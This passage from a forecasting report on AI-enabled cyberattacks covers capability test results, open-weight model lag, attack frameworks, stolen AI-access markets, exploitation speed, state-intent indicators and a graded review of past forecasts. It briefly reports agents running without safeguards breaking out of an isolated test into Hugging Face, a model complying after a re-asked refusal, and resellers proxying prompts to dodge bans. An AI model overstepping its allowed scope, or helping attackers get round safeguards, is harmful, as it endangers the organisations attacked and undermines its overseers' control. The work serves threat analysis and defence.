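Results from tests of what models can do are usually the first indicators to change. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gives models self-contained hacking problems and estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the horizon was 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

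AISI is independent of the developers and repeats its tests, but the tasks in this test are becoming too easy for the models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, and when it lifts that limit, the success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

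A forecaster would do better to follow AISI's cyber ranges, simulated company networks where the attacker starts with a foothold. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the second range, "Cooling Tower". Nobody defends these networks, so AISI cautions that the results don't show how models would do against well-protected ones. Carrier Management (2026) reported a real case in which OpenAI's agents, running without their usual safeguards in what was meant to be an isolated test, broke into the AI company Hugging Face within hours. That attack would probably have taken a person weeks.

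Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Epoch AI had to be careful about versions because some early scores came from a weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Anyone logging these results should record the version tested.

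The index mostly measures how well a model exploits a flaw it has been told about. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding new flaws, because Anthropic's programme for securing software with it came with up to $100 million in credits, and more searching finds more flaws whatever the model. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four false positives when the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked code library, used it. The exploitation result matters more for forecasting misuse, because attackers still mostly use flaws that are already published.

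### From a lab result to an attack

Several things have to happen between a model's high score on a capability test and a case in a threat report. The developer has to sell the model to the public, or someone else has to release a comparable one. Someone has to connect it to hacking tools. Attackers have to start using it, and investigators have to notice the misuse and publish their findings.

Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Attackers used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Mythos Preview had reached selected organisations on 7 April, so nearly five months passed without a known case. Restricted access and safeguards probably explain most of this. Cheaper models were also good enough for the attacks people wanted to carry out, and Anthropic could have missed some misuse, particularly through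 stolen accounts. At least one attacker did want a stronger model, since a thief went after an unreleased one.

The delay before attackers use a new model depends heavily on access. For a model that anyone can buy, a reasonable guess is that attackers will use it within three months. For a restricted one, six to 12 months seems more likely. A rise in the best model's score is therefore an early warning, but its timing is uncertain. It also doesn't show who will benefit, because AISI and Epoch AI test models without a human operator. A trial that gave novices and professionals the same model would be far more useful here, because it would measure the uplift for each group.

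### How soon anyone can download the skill

For most attackers, the best model they can run without interference matters more than the best model overall. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking problems, but on the longer cyber ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, from the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5 on the short problems but fell behind an older, weaker Claude model on one of the ranges, "The Last Ones".

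V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it complied when asked again. For an attacker with little money, price may matter even more than weak safeguards. At the developers' advertised rates, AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at a cyber range costs about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. DeepSeek's low price may help explain why its models keep appearing in cases such as the PaperCut campaign.

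How far to extend this lag is still debated. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that governments no longer think they can keep such abilities away from malicious users. If the four-to-seven-month lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026.

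AISI warned against that extrapolation, and the next test supported the warning. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it became the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, even though its safeguards didn't block the work. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* found that open-weight models had not reached the level of Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose developers give unrestricted access only to approved users.

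The lag between closed and open-weight models does well on all four tests. AISI measures it repeatedly, attackers can't influence it, and it probably leads misuse by two to six months. Open-weight releases help both amateurs and states, but the lag may affect the gap between them. A long lag favours those who can steal a closed model or compel a domestic company to supply one, mostly states. Everyone else can catch up when the lag is short.

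### Free attack frameworks

Scaffolding determines how much of a model's ability an attacker can use. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested, so a determined attacker might get better results from them.

Free frameworks have spread quickly between types of attacker. In February 2026, ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reported that the criminal service Xanthorox relied on the open-source framework Hexstrike. By May, a suspected Chinese group was using Hexstrike too. According to Anthropic, the thief who attacked AI companies and the French-speaking hacktivist both used public frameworks like PentAGI. ARTEX went from release to known malicious use in about a month and reached Chinese state groups in about three.

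Google Threat Intelligence Group saw some attackers experimenting with a free plug-in that gives a coding agent records of more than 85,000 past software flaws, which a Chinese bug-reporting platform collected between 2010 and 2016. The plug-in, which a novice can download in minutes, steers the model towards the kinds of mistake an experienced reviewer would look for.

The time from a framework's release to its first malicious use is a better indicator than the number of downloads. Downloads include security testers, curious students and automated copies, and a developer can inflate them. Timing can also mislead, because people remember frameworks that attackers used, such as ARTEX, and forget the ones they ignored. A forecaster should list new frameworks as they come out and check each one after three, six and 12 months. Otherwise, the forecast will overestimate how often a release leads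 to a wave of misuse.

A reasonable guess is that a new framework is released one to three months before the first published case of its use. Both amateurs and states can download it, so the release doesn't show which group is using it, but the identity of the first users can. No public case has yet confirmed that a low-skill operator used a framework to chain several stages of an attack. Two such cases would be much stronger evidence about amateurs than another state group adopting ARTEX.

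### The market in stolen AI access

Attackers who don't want to use their own accounts can steal someone else's, buy access from a reseller or register accounts in bulk. Stolen keys give criminals cover, free computing power and something to sell. One criminal in Anthropic's ShinyHunters case used a victim's key to run attacks for about three weeks.

There is now an underground market for access to AI tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, by the identity-security company Okta, describes Poison Claude, a reseller that passes customers' prompts to Anthropic and returns the answers. A configuration mistake revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Okta also found services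 that use bots to register fake accounts and pool the free credits that AI companies offer to start-ups, which can be worth up to $350,000 each at Google.

Prices for stolen AI accounts seem most useful as an indicator when tracked alongside the number of accounts on sale. Many sellers set the prices, which respond within days. Google found that average prices more than doubled in 2026, according to Mitchell. This could mean that more attackers want access, or that AI companies are closing stolen accounts faster and making the remaining ones scarce. When prices rise, demand is probably growing if the number of accounts on sale also rises, whereas the companies' defences are probably working if it falls. Google's figure covers only the price, so it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

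The discount on stolen AI access is a more useful indicator than the volume of sales, which could raise false alarms because many buyers may just want a cheap chatbot. Techzine cites one large operation that resold stolen access at 40% to 60% below the retail price. A much deeper discount would suggest that stolen access was plentiful, which matters most to people with little money. State groups can pay full price or run their own models, although some will still want stolen access to hide their identity. Of the supply-based indicators, the discount is the clearest sign of more capable amateurs and petty criminals. Changes in it probably appear one to six months before published cases.

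AI companies could provide a better indicator by publishing how long a stolen API key works before they shut it off. Only they can measure this, but they would have an interest in reporting a flattering number.

### How quickly attackers use new flaws

The number of recorded software flaws rose sharply in 2026, but it is a poor indicator of misuse. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's count for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks AI-assisted searching explains most of the increase. Some of it comes from changes in record-keeping, since catalogues, including VulnCheck's, have expanded and added old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. The share of flaws that attackers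 exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

That steady share is only weak reassurance. If it applied to all 100,000 flaws, attackers would have exploited about 1,400, but VulnCheck added only 884 to its list of exploited flaws in 2025. The share was also 1.4% in the first half of 2026, when there were 495 newly exploited flaws, and attackers have had little time to use the flaws from the autumn. Forecasters are safer following the number of exploited flaws and ignoring the percentage.

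Even then, different measures give conflicting results. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication was about 200, close to the 196 and 194 he gives for 2024 and 2025. The median could fall without attackers getting any faster, because when thousands of new flaws are added to the list, the ones attackers choose will tend to be newer.

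The rise seems clearer in Google's figures. Greig reported that Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a yearly pace about two-thirds higher. The researchers attributed the rise to attackers quickly developing exploits for known flaws, and saw no flood of new zero-days. Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future told Carrier Management that the average time to exploitation had dropped from 72 hours to 24. An average of one day can't include many flaws that attackers first use months after publication, so he and VulnCheck must be describing different sets of flaws. A forecaster should follow one series throughout, because switching between them could create a false trend.

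The count within 31 days is the best choice because the surge in recorded flaws doesn't affect it directly and VulnCheck has published comparable figures for earlier years. It changes at the same time as misuse, but probably one to six months before threat reports show the change. The evidence arrives late, so forecasters should wait about three months before trusting a new reading.

Unlike speed alone, VulnCheck's data on who used each flaw can distinguish gangs from intelligence services, at least for the better-known groups. New flaws linked to named state groups fell by 13% in 2025, with Chinese activity up and Iranian activity down. That fall may shrink with later evidence, because quiet state operations take longer to discover. Of the 2025 flaws that ransomware groups used, 56.4% were first discovered because somebody was already exploiting them. About a third had no public or commercial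 exploit by January 2026, so the criminals using them had made their exploits or bought them privately. This is a sign of capable criminals and isn't evidence about amateurs.

### Signs of state intent

If intent is now what separates states from other attackers, as Anthropic believes, signs of what governments want to do should be the best indicators of state activity, though they are also the hardest to quantify.

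Procurement records come closest to a leading indicator. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned defence firms awarded in 2020. Forecasters could do the same each year for tools that automate intrusions. A contract might appear one or two years before anyone uses the tool. But governments can keep sensitive contracts secret, and many tools for testing one's own defences look the same in these records as tools for attacking someone else's.

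Military doctrine takes even longer and is usually too general to tie to a date. A document that calls for using AI in cyber operations describes an ambition that almost every large military has. Forecasters can use doctrine to decide which countries to watch, but not to answer a question about 2027.

Job advertisements can be counted every month. The useful ones would come from companies that already work for governments and ask for experience with both AI agents and offensive hacking. They might appear six to 12 months before an operation. Security companies hire people with the same skills for legitimate testing, so there would be many false alarms. A single applicant also proves little, as with the one job-seeking student in the Changsha group.

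Leaks provide the most detailed evidence but the least regular. In February 2024, someone published internal files of the contractor i-Soon, including staff chats and records of government customers. Such leaks are too unpredictable to form a series, and the leaker may have edited or forged the files. The Chinese law enforcement user who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports in effect leaked them by accident. Leaks are most useful for checking the other indicators, since they can show when a government started using tools that outsiders noticed much later.

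How established groups use models is probably a more useful indicator than any of these. Techzine reports Google's finding that UNC6508, the Chinese group that spied on North American research institutions for years, runs open-weight models on infrastructure it has broken into, where the model providers can't see its activity. If more groups do this, state operations will disappear from AI companies' reports even as states become more capable. Groups can also ask models for help building tools before using them in live attacks. In the second quarter of 2026, Google saw two China-linked groups trying to build automated attack tools with AI. By October, two Chinese groups were running ARTEX against real targets. They may not be the same groups, but it is plausible that requests for help precede live use by three to six months.

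### Elections and propaganda

Influence operations need their own indicators because software flaws don't predict propaganda campaigns. The simplest is the election calendar, which is public months ahead and which propagandists can't alter much. Several campaigns in Anthropic's September report were timed to elections. Russian state media made up claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 vote there, and the Kenyan marketer was already preparing posts for the 2027 general election. The calendar gives many false alarms, since most elections will probably pass without a campaign that reaches many people. It can help predict when a campaign will happen, but not whether a state is behind it. A state was involved in the Moldovan case, but not clearly in the Kenyan one.

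To see whether AI is making propaganda more effective, a forecaster should watch for automated operations that find a real audience. None of the scored operations at level 3 or above got past Category 3 on the Breakout Scale. According to Mitchell, Google had not seen anyone use interactive AI bots successfully in a live influence campaign as of September. A confirmed success with such bots would matter because experiments have found conversation more persuasive than a static message.

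### A watch list

Better models, cheaper open-weight releases and free frameworks help almost everyone, so they can warn of more capable misuse but not show who is behind it. An indicator can separate amateurs from states only if somebody records who is using the tool, or if it measures something one group needs much more than the other. Few indicators meet either condition. Cheap stolen access and confirmed novices running whole attacks point to stronger amateurs. Flaws linked to state groups, private use of models by those groups, and contracts and job advertisements point to stronger states.

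The thresholds below are judgements, though the second is partly based on arithmetic. A count that averages 200 will usually vary by about 14 through chance, so 250 would be hard to explain as luck. The forecaster should set the thresholds and the source for each reading before looking at new data, then check the list every quarter. Crossing a threshold is a reason to revisit a probability, but is not conclusive by itself.

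| Indicator | Latest reading | Threshold | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models on "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2 stalled partway, July 2026 | One finishes it in 3 of 10 attempts, as GPT-5.5 did | Cannot tell |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | About 200, first half of 2026 | 250 in half a year | Cannot tell |
| Low-skill operators confirmed at level 5 | None | Two within a year | Stronger amateurs |
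| Discount on stolen AI access | 40% to 60% below retail | More than 75% | Stronger amateurs |
| New flaws linked to named state groups | Down 13% in 2025 | Up 25% in a year | Stronger states |
| State groups running open-weight models on servers they control | At least one, UNC6508 | Three within a year | Stronger states |
| Propaganda at level 3 or above that reaches Category 4 | None | One | Depends on the sponsor |

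## Checking earlier forecasts against what happened

The thresholds on the watch list are guesses. People have made similar guesses about AI misuse since at least 2018, and enough time has passed to check several of them, which helps show what forecasters tend to get right and wrong.

### Where the amateur-to-state ladder comes from

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues predicted three changes unless defences improved. More people would be able to carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more targets. New kinds of attack would appear. The typical attack would become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

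The first two changes have happened. A novice developed ransomware with AI help in 2025, and the PaperCut attacker's agents broke into 395 organisations. Brundage and colleagues' leading example of a new attack was voice imitation, which Steve Kramer paid for in 2024.

Their prediction about the typical attack was less accurate. They thought AI would ease the trade-off between attacking many targets and attacking each one effectively, but most attackers still seem to face it. The PaperCut agents took full control of the network at only 12 of their 395 victims, though the attacker may not have finished. Attacks did become harder to attribute, but mainly because a skilled attack no longer suggests that a state is behind it. The forecast had been that automation would do this by putting more distance between attackers and their victims.

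They also described propaganda tailored to individual voters in closely fought districts, but the record to December 2026 contains little of it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported that the Russian-run institute in Latin America was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted, and AI played little part in it.

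The timing is harder to grade because Brundage and colleagues gave no date for the attacks. They set a time limit only on the technology they considered, which had to exist already or be plausible within five years. That period ended in February 2023, when ChatGPT was nearly three months old and people on a hacking forum had already shared scripts made with it.

One of their fictional scenarios has held up well, although they said the scenarios weren't definitive forecasts. In it, AI helps large companies secure their software, and a year or two later organised criminals use the same methods to spread ransomware to devices that nobody has updated. Google announced in November 2024 that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in widely used software, and 18 months later it reported the criminals' AI-built zero-day. The scenario's worldwide ransomware epidemic hasn't happened.

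Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) ranked potential misusers in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, written while OpenAI was deciding whether to release the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model. Brundage and colleagues had not ranked attackers in their work a year earlier. The three tiers were low-skilled people with few resources, moderately skilled programmers who could build a malicious product, and advanced persistent threats (APTs). The researchers monitored forums where people organised abuse, and found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was building tools. They concluded that the threat from the lower tiers was less immediate than they had thought.

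They expected this to change when someone offered an easy-to-use interface, though they couldn't say when. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the forum scripts appeared the following month. This is one of the best predictions in the record because it named the trigger three years in advance. They also expected better tools to narrow the gap between lower and higher tiers without closing it. That looks right too, but almost any outcome short of complete equality would fit.

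OpenAI's researchers used the same tiers a year later in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They judged that the threat from low- and mid-skill actors was "not immediate", but that much more reliable models could change this. For APTs, they consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no difference in operations since GPT-2. The assessment was that language models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had shown that they were much better than existing ways of producing text, and their output was still hard to control.

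So amateurs would need reliable, easy tools, and states would need a clear advantage over what they already had. Neither paper predicted from this that amateurs would come first. Solaiman and colleagues thought APTs were the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2, and they knew that several governments had already experimented with the model.

The condition for states turned out to be wrong. Low cost and convenience were enough for the five groups named in February 2024 to use chatbots, even though OpenAI thought the advantage was small. The GPT-3 paper had noted in the same section that all kinds of attackers like phishing because it takes little money or effort, and the same reasoning would have predicted early use by states.

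They also overestimated how much reliability matters to propagandists. They argued that a bot that writes nonsense 1% of the time still needs a person to filter its posts, which limits how far an operation can grow. But DCWeekly's operators published articles with the prompts still in them. Reliability mattered more in hacking, where the people behind GTG-1002 had to check whether the passwords the AI gave them worked.

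### The NCSC's probabilities

Britain's NCSC attaches numbers to its words, which makes its forecasts easier to grade than the others. It uses a scale shared across British intelligence assessment:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
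| Almost certain | 95% or more |

"Realistic possibility" is the easiest term to misread because it sounds like a small chance but means nearly even odds.

The first forecast, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out on 24 January 2024, three weeks before Microsoft and OpenAI named their five state groups. The NCSC already judged that attackers of every kind, state and non-state, skilled and unskilled, were using AI. It then estimated how much each would gain over two years, on a scale that runs from minimal to moderate uplift, then plain "uplift", then significant uplift:

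| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, their suppliers and organised crime | Less-skilled criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing and other deception | Uplift | Uplift | Significant |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate |
| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
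| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC expected the least skilled attackers to gain the most at deception, and states to remain best placed for advanced operations. These expectations are compatible because novices start from a low base.

Lateral movement was the clearest forecasting error. By September 2025, the state group GTG-1002 was using an AI agent to move between machines inside victims' networks. Some of the banned accounts Anthropic studied had also used Claude for this. The forecast for less-skilled attackers may still be right, since no public case confirms that a novice gained this ability.

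The NCSC made this mistake because it thought it highly likely that only attackers with good training data, expertise and money would manage advanced uses of AI. In practice, attackers rented general-purpose models and connected them to ordinary security tools. The NCSC did see a realistic possibility that these requirements would matter less over time, and it assumed there would be no major AI breakthrough.

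Its dates are also inconsistent. The table of expected gains covers "the next two years", which ended in January 2026, but other judgements run "to 2025". If that means the start of 2025, GTG-1002 happened too late to count against those judgements.

Two of the judgements that the NCSC called almost certain deserve little credit. One was that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks. The NCSC (2024) wrote in its annual review that criminals were using AI to do this, but it was assessing its own forecast and gave no count. The other was that capable criminals would sell AI-enabled tools. They did, but a criminal chatbot called WormGPT was already on sale in mid-2023, before the forecast.

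The second forecast, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out on 7 May 2025. Some of its judgements still have time to run:

| Judgement | Probability | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps attackers exploit known flaws, increasing attacks on systems that aren't up to date | 95% or more | Happened, as with PaperCut |
| AI mostly improves existing methods and doesn't create new ones | 80–90% | Holding |
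| AI tools give a wider range of attackers the means to break in | 80–90% | Happened, as with ARTEX |
| Skilled groups with their own or adapted models get better at finding zero-days | 80–90% | Plausible, but the known cases don't show that such models were needed |
| Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | 25–35% | Disputed |
| Only highly capable states can use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term | None given | Doubtful, since criminals gave agents more freedom than spies did |
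| Skilled attackers still need to stay involved | None given | Probably wrong |

The disputed judgement depends on what counts as "advanced". Google believed that no human was involved in the exploit_agent intrusions, but the system was noisy and used flaws that already had fixes. Someone who thinks an advanced attack must be stealthy or use unknown flaws would say the event hasn't happened yet.

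Even if it has, the NCSC's probability wasn't necessarily a mistake, because about three in ten events that a good forecaster calls "unlikely" should happen. In its next sentence, though, the NCSC stated as a fact that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop", so that claim would be wrong. It also warned that technical surprise was likely, which was sensible but almost impossible to get wrong. It has since published another assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026).

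### OpenAI's finding of no new abilities

From its first report until late 2025, OpenAI repeatedly found that AI made attackers more efficient without giving them new abilities. In October 2025 it found no evidence that attackers were using new tactics or that its models had given them "novel offensive capabilities". Michael Flossman, who leads the company's threat intelligence engineering team, described the gains as incremental, according to WPTV.

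This observation described past cases, though readers could mistake it for a forecast that the pattern would continue. OpenAI's actual forecast at the time, reported in IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025), was that more attackers would use AI to produce malicious code and tools, and they have.

The finding depended heavily on what OpenAI compared its models with. For the Russian-speaking malware developer, OpenAI checked whether the same help was available from several public sources, and it applied a similar test to the Korean-language accounts. Models learn largely from public text, so by this test they will rarely seem to add anything new. The test also doesn't measure whether a particular person could have found, understood and combined that public material, which is what matters for a low-skill actor.

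For OpenAI's own hacking cases, the finding held until at least October 2025. For AI misuse as a whole, it was probably out of date by then, since Anthropic had described GTG-2002 in August. OpenAI's general report of February 2026 covered scams, propaganda and one case of what it called virtual targeting, but no malware or intrusion cases that could test the finding. In April, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) said that attackers used AI to scale attacks, lower barriers to entry and "increase sophistication". This is a noticeable change of tone, though the document also promotes AI for cyber defence.

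Findings from 2026 support the claim that AI hasn't given attackers new methods. None of the operations in Anthropic's September report depended on a new method. The claim also still fits ordinary misuse, since Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May that attackers most commonly used language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting.

The 2026 findings undermine the idea that individual attackers gained no new abilities. The ShinyHunters affiliates took data from systems that, in Anthropic's view, the person directing the agents often didn't understand. A large enough saving in labor also amounts to a new ability. If an agent does 80% of the work, one person can do the work of five, and at 90% the work of ten. An intelligence service with ten people can use that saving to attack more targets, while someone working alone can use it to attempt an operation that used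 to need a team. OpenAI's finding could therefore be true of states and false of amateurs even when the model gives both the same help.

### What surveys predicted

Brundage and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which 62% of respondents at Black Hat, a large security conference, believed attackers would use AI within 12 months. The 62% is the share of respondents who said yes, not the probability that it would happen.

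Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack when they published in February 2018. One of the first widely reported cases came in 2019, when an insurer said that criminals had used a cloned voice to trick a British energy company out of about $243,000. The evidence that the voice was synthetic was thin. The respondents' forecast was probably too early, but nobody can be sure, because AI use often leaves no trace that a victim would recognise.

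Forecasters in a more recent survey erred in the other direction. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) when AI would match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. They typically expected this around 2030 or later, but testing showed that a model had already done it by April 2025.

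The biosecurity survey was about what a model can do, while the Black Hat respondents were predicting what criminals would do with AI, which depends on several further steps. Comparing the two surveys therefore doesn't show that experts have become more cautious. Because of those steps, forecasters can predict misuse too early even when they predict the ability too late.

### Patterns in the errors

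Forecasters did well at predicting that something would become cheaper or spread to more people, but badly at predicting that some group would be unable or unwilling to use it. The GPT-3 paper suggested that language models might not be worth the investment for APTs, and the NCSC thought advanced uses would require unusual resources. Both forecasts relied on a barrier that soon fell. When a forecast depends on a barrier, it helps to estimate how quickly the barrier is falling and what would remove it.

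Since 2024, most forecasts that got the timing wrong have expected change too late. The NCSC made this error on lateral movement, and the CSIS commentary's judgement on autonomous attacks was out of date within months. This doesn't mean forecasters should move every date earlier. Malware that calls a model has existed since at least July 2025 but still isn't common in the published cases, and propaganda at level 3 or above hasn't yet found a large audience.

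Most of the NCSC's mistakes were in statements without a probability. Writing "only" or "will need to" seems to have let it avoid asking how sure it was. Its explicit probabilities have held up better, but several of those forecasts were easy because the trend was already under way. A forecaster who gets many such questions right may still be poor at predicting turning points.

Forecasts about the volume of AI-enabled attacks can't be checked because nobody publishes the necessary figures. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, pointed out that even Anthropic's detailed September report gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects.

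The 2019 and 2020 tiers have a similar problem, because they assume that skill separates minor threats from serious ones. Anthropic concluded from its study of banned accounts that the dividing line was "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning how well someone coordinates AI to do the work. Investigators also often can't tell how skilled an operator is.

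## Writing the forecast and updating it

The earlier forecasts that held up best came with a probability and a deadline, so the two worked examples here have both. They run from early December 2026 to 31 December 2027, just under 13 months. The first gives the probability that a government will formally blame a state for a campaign run with AI agents. The second gives the probability that most of the highly automated cases that companies report in 2027 will be non-state. Both start from a count of past cases, and correcting that count takes most of the effort.

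### Will a government blame a state?

> Between 7 December 2026 and 31 December 2027, will a named government body say on the record that a particular state was behind an intrusion campaign at level 4 or higher? A statement still counts if it says only "likely", if it blames a group that a government has publicly tied to a state body, or if the accused deny it. Statements by anonymous officials or individual legislators don't count. Evidence of the level of AI use may come from the government or from a company's report on the same campaign.

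At level 4, agents carry out the steps of an attack while a person directs each one.

Recent near misses show why the question needs these rules. On 4 December *The New York Times* cited unnamed American officials who suspected hackers tied to China of using ARTEX to breach systems used by the CIA and FBI. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), the White House and the FBI did not respond to requests for comment, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA declined to comment. Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI's public warning the next day did not identify anyone responsible. The warning also referred to "SI-enabled" campaigns, because an executive order requires the FBI to use "super intelligence" for AI, so a question that required the words "artificial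 intelligence" could fail because of the wording alone.

In August, the US Justice Department and the FBI formally accused a Chinese state-sponsored group, QTFY, of creating and running two hacking platforms. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports Beijing's reply that the accusation lacked evidence. Feng's account doesn't mention AI, so the accusation would not have counted, but it shows that the current US administration is willing to name China.

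No government has yet formally attributed any of the state campaigns at level 4 or above on the sheet, so there is no past rate to extend. The forecast needs separate estimates of how often companies report such campaigns and how often a government follows with its own accusation.

### The event-rate formula

If events happen at a steady average rate and don't influence each other, the chance of at least one in a given time is:

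> P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

The rate multiplied by the time gives x, the expected number of events, and exp(−x), which means 2.718 to the power of −x, is the chance that none happens. Suppose there were two campaigns in the last 13 months, or 395 days. The chance of a campaign on any given day is then about one in 200. The chance of 395 such days in a row without a campaign is about 13.5%, which matches exp(−2). So the chance of at least one campaign in the next 13 months is about 86%.

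Anthropic alone has reported two state campaigns at this level, GTG-1002 in November 2025 and GTG-20006 in September 2026. The full sheet has five, because Google described the group that used Hexstrike and Strix, Microsoft described Storm-0940, and CrowdStrike described Vapor Panda. The result depends on where the count begins:

| Counting from | Months | Anthropic's two | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
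| February 2024, the first threat report | 34 | 53% | 85% |
| May 2025, general release of Anthropic's coding agent | 19 | 75% | 97% |
| November 2025, publication of GTG-1002 | 13 | 86% | 99% |

The events are the same in every row, but the formula spreads them over more months when the count starts earlier. For most of 2024 and early 2025, models were probably not good enough to run an attack at level 4. Those months are weak evidence about 2027, so starting the count in February 2024 makes the rate too low.

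Starting in November 2025 has the opposite fault. That date was chosen because a campaign became public then, so the window is certain to contain at least one. Leaving out that campaign, GTG-1002, cuts Anthropic's figure from 86% to 63%. A date unrelated to the cases being counted is better, and the release of a capable agent is a reasonable choice. With all five cases included, the start date makes little difference at this step, but it matters at the next one.

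### Does a government follow?

Governments are slow to accuse each other of hacking. The United States took about seven months to blame North Korea for the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017, and nearly eight to blame Russia for NotPetya, a destructive attack the same year. It blamed Russia for the SolarWinds espionage campaign about four months after the campaign became public. When hackers stole the records of more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel office in 2015, the intelligence chief called China the leading suspect, but no formal accusation followed at the time. People remember these cases because they were huge, and most campaigns that a company attributes to a state never get a government statement.

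The record for the five campaigns on the sheet is zero out of five, but that doesn't mean the chance is zero. A rule for small counts, explained below, puts it at one in seven. That may be too low, because three of the five came out in September or later and governments have had little time since then. If we count only the two that are more than six months old, the same rule gives one in four.

Governments get a new opportunity to make an accusation with every campaign, so the one-in-seven chance of an accusation applies to each of the five expected campaigns. That gives 0.71 expected accusations, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.71), or 51%. Multiplying the 99% chance of another company report by one in seven gives only 14%, because it assumes governments have a single opportunity to act.

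With one in four, the result is 71%. With one in seven and the slower rate from February 2024, it is 24%. The start date now matters a great deal because there are fewer campaigns for governments to respond to. The calculation also assumes that each government decision is independent. If Washington has a policy of not accusing China during other negotiations, five campaigns make an accusation little more likely than one does, and the result falls back towards 14%. Fifty per cent is a sensible starting point, but the probability could be much higher or lower.

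### One Bayesian update

The calculation so far leaves out what happened in the first week of December. To account for that evidence with a Bayesian update, the forecaster converts the probability to odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the answer is yes, divided by its probability if the answer is no.

*China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that American officials now think hackers tied to China were most likely behind several of the breaches, and have grown more confident since November. Leaks like this often come before a formal accusation, but sometimes none follows, as in the personnel-records case. If such a story would have appeared by now in 45% of the futures where a government names a state by the end of 2027, and in 15% of those where none does, the likelihood ratio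 is 45 ÷ 15, or 3.

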